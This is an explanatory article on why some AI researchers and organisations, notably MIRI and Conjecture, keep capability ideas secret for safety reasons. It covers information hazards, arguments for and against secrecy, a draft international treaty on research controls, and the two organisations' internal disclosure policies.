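# Independent researchers who keep AI ideas secret because they think them dangerous

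## Who withholds AI ideas on safety grounds

Some people who work on artificial intelligence keep ideas secret because they believe the ideas would speed up AI development and that faster development is dangerous. They fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. They tend to work alone or in small nonprofits and start-ups, and much of their public discussion takes place on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of advanced AI. It is hard to say how many people withhold ideas for this reason, because only those who disclose that they are doing so can be studied.

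In mid-2025, a LessWrong user called Random Developer commented under the essay *Consider chilling out in 2028* that large language models would not quite reach AGI by themselves, but that "a single, clever insight" would close at least half the remaining distance. Random Developer said they had "a few specific candidates" for the insight, but declined to name them or argue for them because nobody could control such an idea after publication. They reasoned that many organisations could carry out the training in secret, and that a weak AGI might run on a 2028 desktop computer.

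Other users were doubtful, so Random Developer described a job evaluating language models, sometimes with 250,000 requests a day. A year earlier, Random Developer would have guessed that AGI was four or five breakthroughs away, most of them unknown. Since then, one of those breakthroughs had arrived with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A year of experiments and reading had also turned that vague guess into something specific. Random Developer claimed to be able to sketch a research plan, and to believe in it enough to spend about $20,000 on rented processors if AGI were a good thing to bring about.

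The essay's author, whom commenters call Val, replied that there was no way to tell an honest report of a good but complicated argument from a story that spreads because it is frightening. Val treated the claim as a "Well, maybe" and mostly ignored it. Another reader complained that people can't refute an idea they can't see. Random Developer conceded being "likely wrong on the details". The public knows only what the person withholding the idea has said about it.

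### Capability insights and hazards

Random Developer claimed to have a capability insight, an idea that would make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build, rather than safer. Capability insights include small tricks, such as a better way to set a neural network's starting values or to keep its processors busy, as well as the transformer, the 2017 network design on which today's language models are based. Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

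Alignment research can produce capability insights. To find out what goals a network has, a researcher has to work out how it learns and how it stores what it has learned, and understanding why a network learns something badly is a step towards making it learn well. Alignment work also has commercial uses, since a system that does what people want is a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer, came largely out of safety research, and OpenAI then used it to turn a raw text predictor into ChatGPT. Conjecture, a London alignment start-up, took it as certain in 2022 that some of its staff would end up with dangerous capability results.

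The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the general term for such results, "information hazard", in a 2011 paper. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* quotes his definition, a risk from the spread or possible spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because the information must be true, a mistaken theory of how to build AGI is not an information hazard, however much it worries the person who thought of it.

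Bostrom also sorted the hazards by the form the information takes, and *Types of information hazards* collects the definitions. In a data hazard, specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, the general idea is dangerous even without a detailed specification. An attention hazard arises when somebody draws more people's attention to a potent idea that is already public. A capability insight that nobody else has had would be an idea hazard. Random Developer's insight is closer to an attention hazard, because Random Developer reported that several research groups, at least one of them at a leading AI company, were already hard at work on the candidates. Random Developer mainly kept secret which of the ideas in circulation a well-informed outsider would bet on.

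People on LessWrong shortened Bostrom's term to "infohazard", and some began to use it for information that harms whoever hears it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, objected to the double use in *Don't use "infohazard" for collectively destructive info* (2022). A plot spoiler harms the reader who comes across it, and that reader would say "Don't tell me that". But a cheap recipe for making nuclear weapons from household materials doesn't harm its owner, who could even sell it, though everyone is worse off once it spreads. Yudkowsky settled on the word "exfohazard" for information like the recipe, which is safe for its holder to know but harmful if others learn it. One reader replied that biodefence specialists already used "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense and should get to keep it. Both words are still in use,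 and an exfohazard is best understood as one kind of information hazard.

*Self-censorship is probably bad for epistemology* points out that capability insights are exfohazards, meaning that they are dangerous to spread but not to know. A researcher can safely write the code and run the experiment in private, unless they build something dangerous by accident. Worry about spreading such ideas is therefore no reason to avoid thinking about them. But a capability insight is also valuable to the person who has it, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether that person is keeping it secret for safety or for personal advantage.

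### Other reasons for silence

AI companies keep training methods from their rivals for the same reason that other companies keep recipes and formulas secret, and they need not fear a catastrophe to do so. Academics worry instead about priority, the recognition for finding something first, and that worry has grown in 2026. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) reposted in September, the mathematician Terence Tao observed that a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it before the original project has matured. Tao feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions altogether, reversing centuries of open science. A mathematician who kept quiet for that reason would look much like Random Developer from the outside, but the motive would have nothing to do with safety.

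Some ideas also go unpublished through neglect. A researcher tries an idea for an afternoon and it half works, but writing it up would take a month and something else comes along.

One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would end the silence. The owner of a trade secret will license it at the right price, an academic guarding priority will publish when the paper is ready, and someone who never got round to writing will explain the idea in conversation. Someone who is silent for safety should refuse to do any of these, and keep refusing even when they lose money or reputation by it. Random Developer said that even an interesting failure might have led to a job offer somewhere with real resources. Passing that up is some evidence of sincerity but not evidence that the idea works, because a person with a bad idea loses nothing by giving up its rewards.

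### Four claims in one

A researcher who says "I know something that would speed up AI, and I will not say what" is making at least four claims: that the idea is right, that it is new, that AI developers would use it if they heard of it, and that silence delays that use. Each needs its own evidence, and the researcher can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

In the 2025 case, Random Developer had benchmarks, wide reading and a securely stored set of written predictions to help judge whether the idea was right, but had deliberately not paid for the experiment that would have tested it. The claim to novelty was weak from the start because other groups were already working in the area.

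For an idea to be used, developers must notice it, believe it, test it and build it into their systems. Random Developer was thinking less about whether the leading companies would do this than about whether everyone else would. Some improvements are like pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, where each further step costs about ten times as much. Others might be like reasoning, where Random Developer estimated that a university group could add a significant new ability to an existing model for under $5,000. If the missing insight were one of the cheap improvements, publishing it would let anyone with a freely downloadable model use it. That is a coherent reason to worry about publication even when the big laboratories already have the idea, but it rests on a guess about costs that outsiders can't check.

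The sharpest disagreement in the thread was over delay. One critic asked whether a LessWrong comment would make any difference when several leading laboratories were working on the problem. Random Developer answered that timing still matters, since anyone would rather die of cancer in twelve months than in six. The analogy is a good argument for wanting a delay, but it assumes that one person's silence would cause one, which is what the critic disputed.

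Keeping quiet delays something only if all four claims hold, so moderate doubt about each makes a delay unlikely. For example, if a holder gave each claim an even chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of any delay would be one in sixteen. In a real case the four chances would differ widely, and a small chance of preventing a very large harm may still be worth acting on.

### From 2013 to the present

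The practice is much older than ChatGPT. On 8 May 2013 Yudkowsky published a sequel to his essay *Pascal's Mugging*, and a reader commented that MIRI presumably considered a lot of its work too dangerous to describe in public. The reply appears to be Yudkowsky's, since the next commenter quotes the hero of his Harry Potter novel back at its writer. The writer said that not a lot of the work was too dangerous and that, as far as he knew, "No present-day knowledge is imminently dangerous". He explained that MIRI held things back to build up a long-term advantage for projects aiming at "friendly" AI, the older name for aligned AI, over projects aiming simply at AGI. That advantage could not accumulate if researchers shared every line of work until it became dangerous.

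Unlike Random Developer's argument, this one does not require any single idea to be a breakthrough, or even to be harmful on its own. The secrecy is meant to protect a lead made up of many small results. A commenter objected that a group can hide a small, self-contained trade secret, but hardly a large body of knowledge that people have to keep developing. Further down the thread, when readers offered to pay for more articles, someone speaking for MIRI said that the obstacle was "almost never danger" and that writing things up was just hard. This exchange, the earliest in this history, therefore gives two reasons for MIRI's unpublished work, protecting a lead and the difficulty of writing. Outsiders had assumed the reason was immediate danger, but it mostly was not.

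In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that MIRI's research would now be nondisclosed by default, so results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them. AI researchers routinely put their papers online for anyone to read, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. According to Axios, MIRI worried that open publication could help bring about a superintelligent machine with no checks on it. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought the step useful, if only because the rest of the field would see how it turned out.

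Conjecture followed with a written secrecy policy for its own projects, which LessWrong's index of posts on *Information hazards* dates to 29 July 2022. Both organisations were making rules for their own staff, but Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, asked people on LessWrong to keep nearly all AI research, including alignment research, to private conversations between researchers who trust one another. When Random Developer wrote a year later, a reader complained of a "local discourse norm" under which people mention that they have scary ideas without saying what they are.

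The large companies had also begun to publish less. In its charter, as Axios noted in 2018, OpenAI said it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition as well as safety. Either reason could explain the same omissions, so it is impossible to tell from them how much each one mattered. Today the leading developers publish little about how they build their strongest systems. An independent researcher with a private idea therefore has the hardest time checking whether someone else has already had it at the companies where that is most likely.

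## The argument for keeping an idea secret

The fullest public case for secrecy is Leake's 2024 essay against publishing AI research. Leake co-founded Orthogonal, an organisation that works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Unlike Random Developer, she does not claim to have a breakthrough. Her argument covers AI ideas in general. She argues that publishing them helps the people building AI more than the people trying to make it safe, so an idea can do more harm than good even when it helps both groups.

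### Leake's premises

The researcher's first reason for secrecy is that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and they have more resources, so most of the people who could use a published idea would use it to build more powerful systems.

She also thinks that an aligned superintelligence is much harder to build than just any superintelligence, and that more of the work has to be done in sequence, so extra staff can't make up for lost years. Hardly any research helps only alignment. A few mistakes can turn a design for an aligned AI into one for an unaligned AI, and a technique for making AI understandable or helpful will help anyone who uses it.

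Leake adds a more contentious premise, that people who work on alignment tend to reason better than people who work on capabilities. If so, alignment researchers are more likely to have already worked out what they need, and they gain less from reading someone else's idea. She gives no evidence for this premise, but the argument does not depend on it.

Leake very strictly applies an older principle, differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes it as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up the ones that improve safety, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Leake argues that researchers should ask whether an idea helps alignment more than capabilities, and keep quiet about it if it doesn't, however small the effect. Leake applies this even to ideas already in print, because drawing attention to them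 spreads them a little further.

The headcount premise counts against secrecy unless safety research helps capabilities disproportionately. One reader of the essay supposed that ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and that the two groups are equally good. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities work, capabilities would then advance about 10% faster at most. Safety research would lose much more than that if keeping its results secret halved its speed. Leake replied that safety research sometimes helps capabilities far more than its size would suggest, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example, which the reader doubted.

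Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, gives a more careful defence of the premise that alignment takes longer. He supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people would finish them in five years. The other 100 fall into four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, alignment is finished in time. A result that brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24, and alignment fails, even if the same result completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

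Soares chose his dates to illustrate the point. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were ten years away, alignment would fail anyway. He acknowledged that his actual view is more complicated, but he expects serial time to be scarce. His rule of thumb is that many people can observe the behaviour of current systems at once, whereas finding the right concepts may take a new generation of researchers.

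Several readers were unconvinced. One asked whether building AGI also has slow serial steps. If it does, a result that speeds up only the parallel part would hardly bring AGI closer. Another noted that the examples of serial work came from mathematics and theory, while engineers have often worked much faster in wartime. A third found the argument persuasive only if success requires a complete theory of alignment. If researchers can align each generation of AI well enough for it to help with the next, they need only stay one generation ahead.

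Leake's case depends mainly on whether AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Someone who expects them to has far less reason to keep an idea secret to gain a few more months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call relying on AI systems for this work an irresponsible gamble, because early AGIs may be neither aligned nor controllable.

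### Expected acceleration

None of this gives the size of the harm from publishing one idea, and a reader of Soares's note asked for numbers. The four claims that a withholder makes can be turned into a sum:

Expected acceleration = P(right) × P(new) × P(taken up) × g × D

P(right) is the chance that the idea works. P(new) is the chance that developers don't already have it, assuming it works. P(taken up) is the chance that publication would lead them to use it, assuming both. The fraction by which the idea speeds up progress is g, and D is the time the field would otherwise go without it. If g is 0.5, developers do a day and a half's work each day. If they would otherwise have found the idea after two years, publishing it gives them two years at the faster pace, which puts them one year ahead.

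Here are two invented sets of numbers for the same secret idea, one from a confident holder and one from a sceptical outsider.

| | Confident holder | Sceptical outsider |
|---|---|---|
| P(right) | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| P(new) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| P(taken up) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| g | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| D | 730 days | 180 days |
| Expected acceleration | about 210 days | about 20 minutes |

The holder estimates a 58% chance of bringing AI forward by a year, while the outsider estimates a 0.15% chance of bringing it forward by nine days. Their expected speedups differ by a factor of more than 15,000, although their estimates never differ by more than a factor of 16 on any one line.

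This makes such arguments hard to settle. Even if the holder proved to the outsider that the idea works, raising P(right) to 1, the outsider's estimate would rise only to about six and a half hours. The holder would still have to persuade the outsider about the other four numbers. A holder can look for evidence on all four without revealing anything, for example by studying earlier private breakthroughs, how quickly other people found the same things, and what developers did with ideas that became public.

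The formula treats an idea as something that raises the pace of research, but many capability insights are closer to a one-time gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. Publishing such an idea early puts developers ahead only until they would have found it themselves. After that, progress is largely the same as if the idea had stayed secret, unless AGI has arrived in the meantime or developers have used the head start to make further discoveries. For a simple efficiency improvement, the formula therefore probably gives too large an answer, even if the holder uses honest estimates.

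People who expect a catastrophe may not dismiss even a 20-minute delay. Suppose, to invent one more number, that each extra year before AGI adds one percentage point to humanity's chance of surviving it. Then 210 days add about 0.6 of a point, and 20 minutes add roughly one chance in 2.7 million. Multiplied by eight billion people, that is about 3,000 lives. This makes Leake's refusal to excuse small effects easier to understand. But the same stakes also multiply any harm from keeping ideas secret.

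### What silence costs

A LessWrong user called 307th argued in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* that secrecy does a lot of harm in return for what 307th considers a minor slowdown in AI progress. Promising alignment work usually has some bearing on capabilities, so researchers who avoid anything that bears on capabilities will avoid the alignment work that might succeed. They also can't talk freely to one another, and their discoveries don't reach the people building the most powerful systems.

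Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, accepted many of these drawbacks but thought that 307th had missed an important kind of case. Some ideas would matter a lot if true, and if they are true, people will necessarily find them on the way to AGI. Byrnes keeps such ideas to himself until someone else publishes them, an approach he called "a clear win". He can think about them in private in the meantime and discuss them openly afterwards.

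Secrecy does more good and more harm the longer others would take to publish the idea. If they will publish it in six months, secrecy delays both alignment researchers and developers by only six months. If they will take six years, both effects are twelve times as large. Both effects also grow with the probability that the idea is right and the probability that it is new, since a wrong or familiar idea helps nobody. Whether secrecy does more good than harm depends on who would use the idea and how much it would help them.

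On the outsider's earlier numbers, if the idea would speed up capabilities by 5% and alignment by 10%, with the same chance of uptake in each field, publishing would bring AI forward by about 20 minutes and alignment by about 40. The ratio stays at two to one however long rediscovery takes. Soares would object that the minutes are not interchangeable, because progress on work that many people can share doesn't make up for lost serial time. Byrnes's policy is therefore best suited to ideas that alignment researchers can do without for a while, and poorly suited to ideas that a long chain of safety work has to start from.

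Secrecy also prevents criticism. The holder in the example puts P(right) at 0.8, and the people who could show that the idea fails never see it. If one competent critic convinced the holder to lower that figure to 0.05, the holder's own estimate would drop from 210 days to 13. A private experiment can partly replace a critic if the holder is willing to run it and to believe a bad result. A holder who does neither may spend years giving up jobs, collaborators and publications for an idea that does not work.

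Secrecy also deprives the public of a warning. Voters and governments can hardly respond to a danger that nobody shows them, and a working demonstration persuades people more than a forecast does. Leake thinks, though she says she is not sure, that the harm from publicity outweighs this. She argues that when people learn AI is powerful, some become frightened and others decide to build it. In her view, one sufficiently capable builder is enough to kill everyone, and the frightened people will struggle to stop all the builders. Her biggest complaint about OpenAI, ahead of its having built its models, is that it turned them into products and set off a public frenzy.

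That reply is strongest when would-be builders don't yet know what AI can do. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which is about companies rather than individuals, explains that its author used to oppose openness for fear of starting a race, but now thinks the race is to a significant extent happening anyway. If so, a published warning draws in fewer new competitors. An independent researcher, however, can give only a narrow warning, usually that AGI is closer or cheaper than people think. Random Developer gave that warning without the details, and readers largely discounted it.

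### Self-censorship and leaks

The harms described so far come from withholding one idea. *Self-censorship is probably bad for epistemology*, by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, describes what happens when everyone in a community does it. People start to avoid anything close to a dangerous topic. Sometimes they make the point indirectly, but more often they drop the line of thought. Because facts about the world are connected, the habit spreads to subjects that seem unrelated, and the group reasons worse about the problem it hopes to solve.

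DaemonicSigil would not publish the design of a strong AGI either, and looks for ways to limit the damage. DaemonicSigil suggests that trusted groups could share capability research internally and take ideas from outsiders through a public email address. This would attract cranks, so every submission would have to include a working demonstration, and a panel would forward the significant ones. LessWrong could also restrict some posts to logged-in users, perhaps only those in good enough standing. That wouldn't stop a determined reader, but it might make people more comfortable discussing research that is already public.

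The demonstration rule is the most useful of these because it requires the holder to test the idea before anyone else has to worry about it. It would also exclude people who have a sound idea but not the money to test it. Leake's essay is less useful. She conceded that no infrastructure for private sharing existed, and suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves or, if that was too difficult, stop thinking about AI. She accepted that this would make alignment harder to solve, but still preferred it to open publication. Anyone who rejects her premise about serial time has little reason to share that preference.

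A different objection to trusted groups is that a secret shared by a few people does not stay secret. *My Mental Model of Infohazards* starts from the old joke that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead, and infers that the number of people who know a secret is stable only at zero, one or everybody. It also assumes that nothing can be all that dangerous once literally everyone knows how it works. On these assumptions, sharing a secret with a few people protects no one and only gives those few a head start. The essay concludes that anyone who strongly suspects somebody else has the same idea should publish it, after a responsible disclosure process with their government.

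The second assumption is weaker. The essay offers no argument for it, and some harms remain easy to cause and hard to prevent even when everybody understands them. As for the first, a secret doesn't have to last forever to be worth keeping. The essay acknowledges that "permanently stable" differs from "stable for a long time" and says that other people probably care more about the difference. They have good reason to, because someone who wants more time for alignment needs only a delay. But the objection limits how long a group should expect to keep its secret, and every new member shortens that time.

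A commenter on the essay tried to support its conclusion with better premises. The commenter argued that only some dangerous information can be defended against, that one person alone isn't clever enough to tell which kind they have, and that the authorities who could organise a defence don't share that person's values. The person can tell nobody, tell everybody or go through a disclosure process, and the commenter thought the last seemed best. However, no government runs a disclosure process for AI ideas of the kind the commenter had in mind.

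### Common rules instead of private judgement

Individual silence restrains only the people who are already worried. 307th's essay criticizes this kind of restraint and contrasts it with government enforcement, which also binds people who aren't worried. If five people have the same idea and each decides alone whether to publish it, the idea comes out as soon as the least worried of them publishes. Byrnes prefers judging case by case to any blanket policy, but he finds it "annoying and stressful" and expects never to know whether he has chosen correctly.

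The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, would take much of that choice away. Its main purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, chiefly by tracking AI chips and banning the largest training runs. But limits on computing power are not enough if researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. The draft cites an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and an innovation on the scale of the transformer could make them so with little warning.

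Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts certain kinds of research, including training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for systems approaching superintelligence. An international office called the Research Controls division would sort this work into Controlled research, which it would monitor, and Banned research. Countries that sign would have to prevent Banned research on their territory and could not share it, including by teaching or publishing it. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specialised uses of AI would stay legal.

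Article IX deals with people in a position like Random Developer's. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them where the boundaries are and penalise those who cross them. The agency would also provide something Leake could not offer, a secure channel for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" such as dangerous methods.

Researchers would still have to use some private judgement under the treaty. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, restricted any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make them more capable or more efficient, as well as all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. Article VIII in the later draft sets a higher threshold, with words such as "significantly" and "dramatically", and leaves other kinds of AI to be added if they begin to look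 dangerous. That spares a good deal of harmless work, but somebody with an untested idea would have to guess whether it meets the threshold. They could ask the Research Controls division, but they would have to tell it something about the idea. Every signatory has a representative in the division, which also receives the reports of inadvertent discoveries. Anyone who thinks that even small secrets get out would worry about telling so many people.

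Enforcement would be hardest against independent researchers, who are the most likely to face the choice of whether to keep an idea secret. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, few enough for governments to monitor many of them. But they admit that a project on a new kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. A publication is much easier to detect than a private experiment. They suggest that countries begin by restricting the publication and funding of research, on the grounds that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

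Advocates of secrecy also point to precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Courts have not settled whether this "born secret" doctrine is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies forbid inventors to disclose or even use their inventions. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed on guidelines for work with recombinant DNA that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, though the guidelines restricted what they did in the laboratory rather than what they could say.

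When the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft describes how the United States and China might reach one. They would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then share information about their most powerful systems, and then negotiate limits on training that each could verify. The binding restrictions on research would come only with the final agreement.

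## How MIRI and Conjecture kept research secret

MIRI and Conjecture published their rules for keeping research secret, and former staff and outside critics have described how the secrecy worked in practice. Individuals who keep an idea secret rarely leave a record of how they did it.

Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the older of the two organizations, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem now called alignment. Its best-known results are mathematical. For example, MIRI researchers working on logical induction showed how an ideal reasoner could give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

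### What MIRI withheld

In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research, based on ideas from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a network a little at a time to reduce its errors. This works well but produces systems that are very hard to understand. Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI was looking for an entirely new foundation for AI, as widely usable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. Staff were also trying to build parts of a thinking system whose reasoning people could follow, and to experiment with some deep alignment problems in software. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

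Soares wanted "deconfusion", by which he meant the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For instance, students today can avoid the confusion about infinity that troubled the best mathematicians of 1700, because later mathematicians worked out the right concepts. He did not expect the new methods to beat ordinary machine learning on speed or cost, or to sort cat pictures any time soon, and he guessed that most outsiders would think the work had no practical use.

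By MIRI's own description, then, the withheld work was not a recipe for a more powerful AI.

### Five reasons and five costs

MIRI expected to make exceptions to its 2018 rule mainly when releasing a result would have a specific safety benefit. Soares gave five reasons for the rule. The first was that MIRI was in a hurry, because it thought AGI was likely to cause a catastrophe and did not know how long it had. The second was that its results were too raw to be much use to other people. Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. The third was that researchers would make faster progress if they did not have to explain and justify their hunches to a wide audience.

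The first three reasons would apply just as well to harmless research. The fourth was the fear that a clearer understanding of alignment would lead to capability insights, and the observation that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this. The fifth was that researchers had been checking each idea for danger before mentioning it even to colleagues, though many of their fears turned out to be silly. Secrecy let them share ideas inside MIRI at once and check them only if somebody wanted to publish.

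Soares used two examples to explain why such dangers are hard to judge in advance. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number to show how large the rounding error could be. This doesn't make calculations faster, and MIRI could safely publish an alignment result of that kind. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. If MIRI's results were more like probability theory, publishing them might speed up AI years later in ways that nobody could foresee. Soares didn't know which kind they were, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

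The claim about freer thinking was based on some experience at MIRI, which had held retreats and set aside rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be released without a lengthy and irritating process. Researchers, including Soares, reported that their brainstorming there went on longer and ranged more widely. Outside those rooms, many had been flinching away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to think through. DaemonicSigil described much the same habit as a cost of secrecy, whereas Soares blamed it on working in public. Soares's evidence is what researchers said about their own thinking, and he did not report any comparison of the ideas themselves.

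He also listed five costs:

- MIRI would have fewer chances to try out possible recruits.
- It could no longer speed up safety researchers elsewhere by sharing insights as they came.
- Visitors and outside scholars could give it less useful feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would bring social strain and administrative work.

Soares planned to make up for some of the lost recruiting and was not very worried about the second drawback, because few people outside MIRI were using its theories. He expected the other three drawbacks to take full effect. Even so, he predicted the policy would speed up MIRI's research significantly.

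MIRI was still able to raise money for work its donors mostly could not see. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy and chose not to hold a winter fundraiser. It also continued to publish some theory that year, including Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities under consideration. MIRI warned readers that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

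### The research "largely failed"

At the end of 2019, MIRI described progress on its secret research as steady but the concrete results as disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) published a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. It was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others moved on to other experiments.

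Soares was unsure why it had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the theory might have been wrong. If the theory was wrong, there was probably little worth hiding. But if MIRI carried out a good idea badly, a better-organised team might have succeeded with it, and secrecy could have mattered a great deal. A much larger company might even have solved a problem that was too hard for MIRI.

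MIRI gave up the project because it no longer expected to supply an understandable foundation for AGI in time, but even a half-finished method could have given somebody a useful idea for training ordinary networks. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because MIRI has revealed so little. In 2020 Soares added only that he had been looking for practical foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent, which readers of the 2018 announcement already knew.

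Secrecy may have contributed to the failure. If the theory had a flaw, an outside critic might have spotted it in 2018. But researchers working in public might have gone back to censoring themselves and made even less progress. The slow pace is only weak evidence against Soares's prediction of a significant speed-up, because nobody knows how fast the work would have gone without the rule.

AI developers have since built far more capable systems with gradient descent, the method MIRI hoped to replace. Soares wrote in 2018 that the danger of publishing would matter less if deep learning was already close to AGI, because MIRI's theory would then have little time to influence how people built it. In hindsight, publishing MIRI's work would probably have made little difference to AI progress, but Soares could not have known that then, and he was unwilling to choose a policy that was safe only if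 AGI was near.

MIRI's leaders then lost most of their remaining hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. In 2023, encouraged by how seriously politicians and the public took the danger after the release of ChatGPT, they prioritized policy and communications over research. MIRI had stopped trying to explain its research in 2018, but it now wanted to explain its views to as many people as possible. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argued to a general audience that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, and that governments could prevent it with an aggressive enough response. Soares, by then MIRI's president, was still calling for limits on advanced AI in October 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026). These arguments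 are about AI in general and give outsiders no new way to judge the withheld research.

### Conjecture's three levels

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture as a for-profit company in late 2021. It raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. Leahy and Black had co-founded EleutherAI, a research collective that trained large language models and released them for anyone to use, but they were much more cautious at Conjecture.

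MIRI had one default for most of its research, whereas Conjecture's staff classified each project separately under the company's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). The policy covered only information that bore directly on AGI capabilities, not facts that would merely embarrass the company. A new theory, a new technique or a piece of code that trained networks faster would count. The policy also covered the news that Conjecture was using, or even interested in using, a technique that someone else had already published, because this news would draw attention to the technique. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard.

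There were three levels:

- **Secret.** Only people on a written list could know about the project. Everything related to it was secret, unless the members agreed in writing to exempt a particular fact.
- **Private.** Staff could discuss the project within a looser group, such as the whole company or part of the alignment community, but could not write about it in a paper or on a forum. Conjecture told them to use this level sparingly because its boundaries were vague.
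- **Public.** Staff could tell anyone, including their mothers. Conjecture assumed that it could never take such information back.

Leahy served as "infohazard coordinator" and had access to every secret and private project. He and the project's leader chose the level together, but the rules favoured secrecy. Anyone could ask to start a project as a secret, and it was up to Leahy to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start that way. Changing the level later took more agreement:

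| Change | What it required |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Consent of every project member and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Consent of every project member, and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public to private | Discouraged: anything dangerous enough to withdraw should probably become secret |
| Public or private to secret | A convincing case to the coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader |

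Under these rules, the most worried person on a project determined when its results came out. One reader noticed that the more people knew a secret, the harder it became to release. If each of ten members had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all ten would agree only about 35% of the time. The rules did not apply to anyone outside Conjecture, so another group with the same idea could still publish it first.

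Conjecture kept its lists of names short because of a similar calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 21%. Even at 99% each, it is 74%. To let someone new into a secret, a member had to ask the project's leader and give the other members a chance to object. Leahy settled any disagreement, and could veto a unanimous decision if he had private information against it. Staff were also supposed to share secrets in conversation rather than in writing where possible.

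Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements and said it would dismiss anyone, including executives, who leaked on purpose. Leahy would judge whether a leak was deliberate, or Alfour would if Leahy was the suspect. The company would treat honest mistakes more leniently so that people would report them quickly. If asked directly, staff had to admit that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why. The whole company was to review the policy every three months.

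A reader who generally liked the policy worried that Leahy would become a bottleneck. A team might wait weeks for permission to consult a colleague, then discover that the colleague could have saved them months. The reader suggested making the coordinator responsible for answering very quickly. An individual working alone doesn't have this problem, since nobody else has to approve a conversation.

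### Criticism of Conjecture

Yudkowsky, Byrnes and several other alignment researchers had given feedback on the policy, and Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt something like it. Conjecture later said that many had expressed support but none had publicly committed to a similar policy.

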